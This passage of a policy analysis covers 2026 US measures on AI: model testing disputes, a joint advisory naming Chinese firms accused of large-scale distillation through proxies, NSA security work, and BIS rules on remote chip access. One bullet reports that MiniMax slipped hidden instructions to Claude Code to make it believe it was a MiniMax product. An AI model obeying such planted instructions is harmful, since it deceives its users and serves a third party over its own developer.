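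Commerce can use export law to stop a single release without a permitting scheme, although the administration is technically right. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, export law does not easily cover remote use of a model, so a developer might well win in court. But the developer would have to keep the model off the market, or risk prosecution, while it waited for a ruling. The June requirement lasted 18 days and ended before any judge ruled on it.

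The dispute would be settled if a developer with a covered closed model declined early testing and released the model anyway. If BIS did nothing, the administration's description would look accurate. If BIS sent the developer a letter citing a specific danger, of a kind that would also have stopped a company that had cooperated, that would be ordinary export control. But if it sent a letter to the company that refused while an equally capable model from a participant stayed on sale, that would be strong evidence of licensing.

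If every company cooperated, that would not show whether they did so out of fear or because they found the tests useful. Better evidence would be the framework's text, the dates when testing ended and models were released, and testimony from executives about what officials told them. If a company's refusal led to a letter from BIS, outsiders might not learn of it, because these letters can stay private.

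The critics' account of what happened with GPT-5.6 fits the record so far better. But that launch came before the framework was finished and in the weeks after the Anthropic shutdown, and a single launch is weak evidence of how officials will treat later ones.

Critics also disagree about the remedy. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, and wants Congress to grant that power along with disclosure rules and court review. It worries that officials could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also fears political abuse but concludes that the government should not build a choke point at all. It proposes that developers share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, through the existing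 voluntary channel.

De Mooy's compromise comes from export law. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that triggered controls, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. It could similarly announce that, for example, a model able to carry out a whole network intrusion without help will face review. Some developers would train their models to stay just below the published threshold, but publishing it still seems worthwhile because the others could find out whether they are subject to review.

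### The September advisory

Early testing does not limit what customers can extract from a model once it is on sale. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Defense took part through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA. The FBI belongs to the Justice Department, and Commerce was not an author.

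A developer that distils a stronger model can ask the kinds of questions it wants its own model to handle, then train only on the good answers. If the developer can also get the stronger model to write out its reasoning, its own model can learn the method as well as the answers.

The quantities are manageable. A developer that wanted better programming skills might send a million problems and get back 5,000 tokens for each:

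10⁶ × 5,000 = 5 × 10⁹ tokens

At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $100,000. That is only about 0.01 per cent of the 40 trillion tokens on which a large model might train, but it can be plenty for the last stage of training. By then the model has already been trained on most of the internet, and the developer is teaching it to reason, write code or use tools.

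The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They named the models each company had used and often the skills it was after:

- DeepSeek used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train R1 and V3.
- Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3.
- Alibaba wanted better software engineering and customer-service dialogue for its Qwen models.
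- MiniMax slipped hidden instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make it believe it was a MiniMax product.
- StepFun worked on coding and agentic functions for Step 4.
- Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

The Moonshot accusation suggests how quickly a model can be copied. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was already making the accusation in July, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Fable had been available for three days in June before the shutdown and did not return until July 1.

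The companies sent their requests through intermediaries to hide their identities. Some requests went through cloud providers or aggregators, which resell access to many models and remove information about the user. Others went through "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that bypass a developer's regional restrictions. Teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and when a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

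The evidence is detailed, but some of it is inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled the models on its list between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or combined several campaigns into one account. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. These problems don't make the general accusation doubtful, since OpenAI and Anthropic had separately complained of large campaigns, but they are a reason not to rely on every detail.

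The agencies' larger claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. Billions of tokens alone can't establish this, because it depends on how much worse the Chinese models would be without them. Kratsios had been more careful in April, when he said that distillation lets foreign developers release models that "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

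The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of data from distillation. In the example above, buying the answers would add less than 2 per cent to that figure. The figure also leaves out the much larger amount that American companies spent building the models that gave the answers.

### Advice to developers, and China's reply

The agencies recommended that developers look for suspicious behaviour, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance. They also advised developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less valuable. Finally, they recommended that developers share their findings with other developers, cloud providers and aggregators, because a campaign spread over five companies may look harmless to each of them.

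Sharing is the most promising of these. The advice to alter answers is riskier, because suspicion is often wrong. Suppose a service has 10 million users, including 1,000 distillers, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the distillers but wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary users. It would flag 950 distillers and about 10,000 innocent people. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objected that these customers would get worse answers without being able to tell. For a programmer at a hospital, a subtly wrong answer could be worse than a blocked account. Developers could reduce the harm by altering only the features that distillers value most, such as the written-out reasoning, and not the final answer.

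Liu Chang, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, rejected the accusations as a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The embassy had denied similar accusations earlier in the year, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property (TechRadar). The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing ordered them.

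### Why distillation falls between the tools

A company can distil an American model using only the text of its answers, without the weights leaving the country. Most of that text is not export-controlled. BIS could argue that certain answers are controlled technology, but a distiller can learn a great deal from a million ordinary programming exercises, none of which would need a licence by itself.

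Copying a model's abilities through its answers doesn't require breaking into a server. A developer could meet RAND's highest security level, with isolated networks and guards at the door, and others could still copy much of a model's ability this way, because the model is built to answer questions. The security terms that Congress ordered for defence contracts mention the extraction of models' abilities in the Defense Department's AI policy, but a public chatbot has to accept questions from the public.

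The remaining option is to identify the customer. Developers' terms of use forbid distillation for rival models, and the agencies say the Chinese companies broke them, but a contract is of limited use against someone who signed up under a false name through a reseller. Hidden identities would also undermine Commerce's broad theory that using a model counts as exporting it. Under that theory the American seller needs the licence, so it would be liable for customers it had failed to recognise, while the Chinese company carried on through another proxy.

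Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Listing a company would not stop it from querying models through a proxy, but could cut off its legal access to American chips, which are harder to hide than queries. The threat is less convincing because BIS has approved AI chip exports to Alibaba, one of the six companies in the advisory.

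CISA could do little more than it already had. MeriTalk reported that its acting director, Nick Andersen, issued a statement urging companies to act. Another essay in Just Security argues that developers' own technical defences have not changed the incentives of Chinese laboratories, and that the government has a separate interest in keeping these abilities out of Chinese military systems. Both points seem right, but they support penalties and shared intelligence more strongly than they support requiring a licence for every foreign chat.

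### The NSA's December statement

On December 8 the NSA announced that it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). Trump had ordered this kind of help in his June 5 memorandum. Such help addresses the theft of weights and the recruitment of insiders much more directly than the testing framework does.

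The statement was also a defence of the agency. Two days earlier Reuters had reported that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI research in cryptography, and that laboratories had paused such work under pressure from it. The possible rules included:

- security clearances for people doing sensitive work on codes with AI
- limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption
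- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result

The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" but did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

Caution is reasonable because a model that found a practical attack on a common cipher could expose bank transfers and military messages before anyone had a replacement ready. But clearances generally go only to US citizens, so the first rule would shut out many of the laboratories' foreign researchers, including permanent residents, whom export law treats like Americans. The NSA also has no general authority over private research, so it would need the companies' consent or another legal basis.

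### Security as a government duty

Some people think partnerships with willing companies are too weak. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of leading AI laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. A developer whose weights are stolen loses some revenue, but the rest of the country may face a foreign military with a first-rate hacking model, so a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on guards and isolated networks.

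Giving the government such a duty would be easier than imposing one on the companies. The President can immediately order the NSA to offer protection, but he would need a contract, a law such as the Defense Production Act, or new legislation to make a company accept it.

If taxpayers covered the cost of RAND's highest level of security, they would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. The largest companies could afford to pay for it themselves, but a smaller competitor might not be able to. Tying the requirements to a model's abilities, as Congress did for defence suppliers, would spare most small developers. A company whose model could do serious damage in the wrong hands can reasonably bear part of the cost of guarding it.

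Describing a laboratory's defences publicly would help people trying to get past them, but if the defences stayed secret, the public could not tell whether they worked. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were already calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc" in August, while the administration agreed on secret safety measures with companies. Inspectors who report to Congress in closed session could check the defences without publishing them. The government could still release basic figures, such as how many laboratories had met a given standard.

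Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, takes a milder view than Feldman and colleagues. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he discusses the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force launched in early October. He argues that self-regulation can be effective but that security requires working with the government.

Working with the NSA in particular would put a company in an odd position, because the same agency would guard the company's weights, judge whether its next model was dangerous, and use that model against foreign networks. If the company's researchers found a flaw in a widely used cipher, they would probably want to publish it so that people could switch to a safer one, but the NSA might want to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. A company that depended on the agency for protection would find it hard to refuse.

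## November and December 2026: Commerce restricts remote computing and Congress writes chip controls

Guarding a laboratory's weights does not stop a foreign company from training its own model. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could do this by renting, in another country, American chips that it was not allowed to buy. On November 19, BIS restricted the practice when it published the 132-page *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

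The rule took effect the same day. BIS relied on ECRA to issue it without taking public comments first, and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. In the text, BIS mostly uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, rather than "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's name for the technology.

### A control on what the chips are for

BIS wrote an end-use control, one of its catch-all rules, instead of declaring that renting out computing power is an export. A company now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. BIS looks at where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters,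 so the Singaporean subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese.

BIS will decide applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control covers the chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory. American export law normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small amount of American content. That exemption does not apply here if the exporter knows of a forbidden use, even if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

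An operator that starts supplying significant computing to a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived also needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption spares Chinese-owned shopping and video apps that serve customers around the world. It may be hard to police, because chips used to rank videos can also train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole machines may not see what its customer runs on them.

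### How much computing is "significant"

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the same measure of chip speed that BIS used in its 2025 rule. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A data centre can therefore supply about 760 H100s without reaching the limit. Newer chips score higher, so it takes fewer of them.

This is a small cluster by the standards of the leading developers. At a realistic 40 per cent of their full speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. To reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned control on model weights, they would need:

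10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds

That is about ten and a half years, too long for anyone to train a leading model from scratch this way. But a customer just under the limit could still do substantial training. DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost $5.6 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that sum buys 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 chips would supply in about five months.

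Distillation can require much less. Suppose a company already has a model with 400 billion parameters and wants to train it on five billion tokens of answers from an American one:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²² operations

The same 760 chips could do that in about eleven hours. The rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to build a strong model to start from, but does very little to stop the company from then copying skills from Claude or GPT.

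A customer might also try to stay under the limit by renting from several data centres. BIS counts "linked" data centres together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, each rental might stay below the limit. But chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the three sites to do this could make them linked. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, because each site can serve different users. The limit therefore restricts running models less effectively than training them, although BIS wants to restrict both.

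BIS refers in one place to computing for "companies" and in another to computing for "an entity", which leaves some doubt about whether an operator with several small Chinese customers should count them together. A cautious operator would. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve such customers from the rest.

### A data centre in Malaysia

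Suppose a Malaysian company bought 4,000 H100s in 2024 for a data centre in Johor. It rents 1,000 of them to a Singapore-registered robotics firm with a parent company in Shenzhen.

The robotics firm would have needed a licence to buy those chips, because BIS has required one for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since November 2023. Some exporters thought the requirement had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS said on May 31, 2026 that it still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The Malaysian company needed no licence to buy the chips, and it could rent them to the robotics firm without one because renting them out was not an export under BIS's 2009 letter.

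Under the new rule, the operator first has to add up what it supplies. The firm's 1,000 chips score 15.8 million, over the limit. Because the operator was already serving the firm when BIS published the rule, it has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't repossess chips in Johor, but an operator that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers to competitors that can.

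The operator could also reduce the firm's share to 700 chips, which score about 11.1 million. It could then keep serving the firm without a licence, provided it had no similar customers. If it had signed the firm as a new customer in December 2026, it would have needed a licence before supplying more than the limit, with no 90-day period.

| Transaction | In practice before November 19 | Since November 19 |
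|---|---|---|
| The Chinese-owned firm buys 1,000 H100s for its own site in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| The Malaysian operator buys 1,000 more to rent to that firm | No licence | Licence, because of both the use and the destination |
| The Malaysian operator buys 1,000 more to rent to Malaysian hospitals | No licence | Licence, because of the destination |
| An American company buys 1,000 for its own Malaysian data centre, to rent to the hospitals | No licence | No licence, if the required reports are filed |
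| The American company rents those 1,000 to the Chinese-owned firm instead | No licence | Licence, because of the use |

### Finding out who the customer is

BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must find out whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau owns or controls a customer, directly or through other companies. The operator in Johor would have to trace the Singapore-registered robotics firm's shareholders back to Shenzhen.

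The operator would also have to ask whether a customer was reselling the computing, because the control covers indirect access. A customer that was a cloud company with no Chinese owners could still cause a problem if it passed most of its capacity to Chinese users. As with other export rules, avoiding awkward questions does not protect an operator.

A determined customer can still lie and hide behind resellers and proxies, as the companies in the September advisory on distillation did. But large amounts of computing are harder to hide than questions to a chatbot. At $2 per chip per hour, 760 chips cost more than $1 million a month, and an operator can reasonably investigate a customer that spends that much.

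A Chinese company might instead design its own AI chips and have a foreign factory make them, perhaps by ordering through a design firm in a third country. Factories and packaging companies already had to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips unless they could show otherwise. BIS has now narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption for designers it has not approved or authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

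### Five more countries

The licence requirement for Malaysia in the table also applies to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in all five, meaning chips sent there may end up elsewhere. It also restored the earlier licence requirements for countries it associates with national-security or missile-proliferation concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, but he does not have to consult Defense.

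Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without a licence. In return, BIS requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster says this duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips.

The exemption has a security rationale, since BIS can more easily inspect an American company's records and punish it for breaking the law. But it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. A Malaysian operator with only Malaysian customers has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. The administration had objected to the AI Diffusion Rule partly because it treated dozens of countries as second-tier, and the new rule treats five countries in a similar way.

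BIS also threatened to penalise governments that tolerate evasion, with measures such as import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system. This gives the five governments a reason to police their own data centres, which would help BIS because its agents need those governments' cooperation to investigate there.

### Chips abroad and remote access itself

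The November rule applies only when a chip crosses a border or its use changes in a foreign country. Neither happens when a data centre in Virginia buys chips from an American supplier. BIS refers in one passage to data centres "wherever located", but it describes the rule as restricting exports and transfers to "overseas" ones. A Chinese-owned company can therefore apparently still rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence, although it would need one to use the same number in Johor.

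This result is strange if the aim is to deny the company computing power, but it is easier to explain legally, because BIS has long had authority over exports and end uses. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the rule materially narrows, but does not entirely overturn, the earlier position that cloud computing is outside the regulations.

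Congress could let BIS control remote access directly by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill because, he told the House, China can "access our tech through the cloud" while existing controls apply to physical exports. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not.

The bill would expand Commerce's powers but would not itself require anyone to get a licence. BIS could then write a rule under which the robotics firm would need permission to connect to the machines, whether they were in Johor or Virginia. BIS would not have to wait for a shipment or a change of use, and it could set a limit below 12 million or no limit.

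In June 2026, Commerce treated remote use of two Anthropic models as an export, on weak legal grounds. The bill might strengthen its position by giving it express power over remote access, but BIS would still have to show that a model was an item covered by export law. The November rule made that harder in one respect, because it removed the only control list entry that named model weights.

### What is left of the AI Diffusion Rule

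BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November, after leaving it unenforced for eighteen months. No general control on model weights remains. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091, the classification for weights, and several licence exceptions among the provisions that BIS removed. A developer sending its weights abroad now has to consider only who will receive them, what the recipient will do with them, and whether BIS has sent the developer a letter.

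According to Morrison Foerster, two parts of the 2025 rule remain: an exception for manufacturing advanced chips, and the worldwide reach of the rule that brings chips made abroad with American technology under American law. BIS needs that reach because most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States.

The security standards for data centres are probably no longer in force. In 2025 BIS made them conditions of an exception for model weights and of Validated End User status. It has now withdrawn all but a few of the AI Diffusion Rule's changes, and neither of the two parts above covers data centre security. Some form of Validated End User status may continue, because Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the 2025 version as an update of an existing programme.

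BIS could still write security conditions into an individual licence. If it approved the operator in Johor, it could require cameras, inspections or limits on who entered the building. These would help keep the chips at the approved site but would do little to protect American model weights, because the models on those machines would belong to the Chinese-owned customer.

### A BIS rule that BIS did not write

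In its press release announcing the rule, BIS (2026) said that Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's committee for coordinating foreign and defence policy, had written the text and that BIS had acted on their instructions. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The week before BIS announced the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting advanced chips to China. Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). He suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. Trump left for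 Asia on the day of the announcement, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

The statement may have been meant to credit Treasury or to shift blame to it. Either way, Commerce's legal authority over exports did not let it decide this policy alone. Unlike State, Defense and Energy, Treasury has no regular vote on licence applications, yet it wrote a rule that will produce many of them. BIS still has to process the applications, answer exporters' questions and defend the 12 million limit, which may be awkward if it would have chosen a different limit.

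Defense's influence is harder to judge. The Secretary of Defense sits on the National Security Council, so the department could have contributed there. Its formal role comes mostly after other officials have decided which exports need a licence, when it will still be able to review applications as usual.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China and a critic of export-control loopholes, called the rule an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

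### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

The Megaspeed case shows how long an investigation of this kind can take. Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Johnson cites reports that its former head, the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion in deals for Nvidia's chips, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

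Commerce and the Justice Department described their investigation in a joint statement on November 16, which ABC News summarised:

- In 2024 Commerce began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company.
- In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Commerce's agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Huang.
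- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Seventeen months after the inspections, the departments were still promising to apply "the full extent of the law" to any criminal conduct. Complicated fraud cases often take that long, and prosecutors need stronger evidence than BIS needs to refuse a licence. But chips lose much of their value in a few years, so a Chinese developer may have finished using them before a court decides whether it was allowed to have them.

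Singapore also investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia. Such cases are difficult for Homeland Security because its customs officers can stop an unlicensed shipment at an American port but have no general power to search a warehouse in Singapore or count the servers in a Malaysian data centre. BIS agents could inspect Megaspeed because the local police worked with them.

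The November rule should make some violations easier to prove. In a case like Megaspeed's, investigators previously had to show that the chips had gone to a forbidden place or recipient. They can now also act if the chips stayed in Malaysia and the operator knowingly rented too many of them to Chinese companies. Customer contracts, payments and the monthly reports on American-owned sites would be useful evidence.

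It remains in dispute whether past rentals that gave Chinese companies remote access were lawful. BIS takes positions on this in the rule that Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. In May 2026 BIS had told genuine data centre operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips until further notice. An operator that relied on this statement and on the old letters about cloud computing would have a reasonable defence.

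BIS has been less consistent about tracing ownership in its other export rules. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on Entity List companies to their affiliates, which would have made it harder for a listed company to buy through a subsidiary. It then suspended the change from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). During that year, sellers still had to check for a Chinese parent when exporting advanced AI chips, but had less need to check for a listed parent when exporting many other goods.

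### Three bills on chips

While BIS restricted rentals in Malaysia, it allowed some chip sales to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. BIS later cleared more than 879,000 chips for Chinese buyers, over a thousand times as many as the roughly 760 H100s that an overseas data centre can rent to them without a licence.

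The two policies are compatible, since under both BIS wants to examine customers before they get computing power. But if BIS approves most sales to China, its limit on rentals will achieve little, because a company that can buy H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen has less need to rent them in Johor.

Members of Congress want to take some of these decisions away from Commerce or tell it how to make them. ABC News describes three proposals before the Senate, which correspond to the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts. None had become law when BIS issued its rule.

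| Measure | What it would do | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China | Congress, at Commerce's expense |
| Chip Security Act | Have Commerce track AI chips to prevent diversion | Commerce |
| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers | Mainly Commerce, if it enforces the pressure through export controls; State would probably handle the diplomacy |
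| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control use of covered items over a network | Commerce |

The AI Overwatch Act would have the greatest effect on the balance between the branches of government. Currently, BIS and the reviewing departments can approve a chip sale without asking Congress, and lawmakers may learn the details much later. If lawmakers could examine a licence before the chips left, they could object in time. But reviews would delay sales, and members might judge a sale by its politics instead of its effect on China's computing power. Supporters can reply that politics already affects these decisions, since Trump suggested that Lutnick had been thinking about relations with Beijing.

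Tracking would address the weakness that Megaspeed exposed. If tracking could confirm that a chip was still in Malaysia, BIS could rely less on paperwork and inspections. But a location check would not show who was using the chips, so an operator would still pass after renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese-owned firm. The November rule and the Chip Security Act would therefore work better together.

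The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. Dutch and Japanese companies sell equipment that chipmakers find very hard to replace, and American companies complain, with some justification, when foreign competitors make sales that Washington forbids American companies to make. Matching Dutch and Japanese controls would also slow China's efforts to make its own AI chips. But if allies resent the pressure to adopt them, they may be less willing to help American agents investigate smuggling.

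### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress often puts measures like these into the annual defence authorisation act, because it passes one nearly every year. Congress used the previous act to order security standards for Defense's AI suppliers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is the next such bill. Its text of December 8 refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the House and Senate armed services committees. The bill's number was still blank, so neither chamber had yet passed this version.

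The bill also covers much more than the armed forces, with separate divisions on the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. Lawmakers can attach a chip control to such a bill even if the control would struggle to get its own vote in the Senate, but members then have little chance to debate it on its own.

Some of the bill's research provisions would give Defense work related to AI security, including a pilot programme on automated tools that manage the security of data in AI systems. Such tools generally search an organisation's computers for sensitive files and check who can open them, so they could show, for example, that too many employees have access to a folder of training data or model weights. Defense would also study its need for semiconductors, and the bill would write Defense's existing research security programme into law.

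These are modest steps. Defense can learn from a pilot which tools are worth buying, and it could later ask its suppliers to use them under the security framework that Congress ordered in 2025. But a pilot alone does not require a developer to guard anything, and a company that does not work with Defense could ignore the results.
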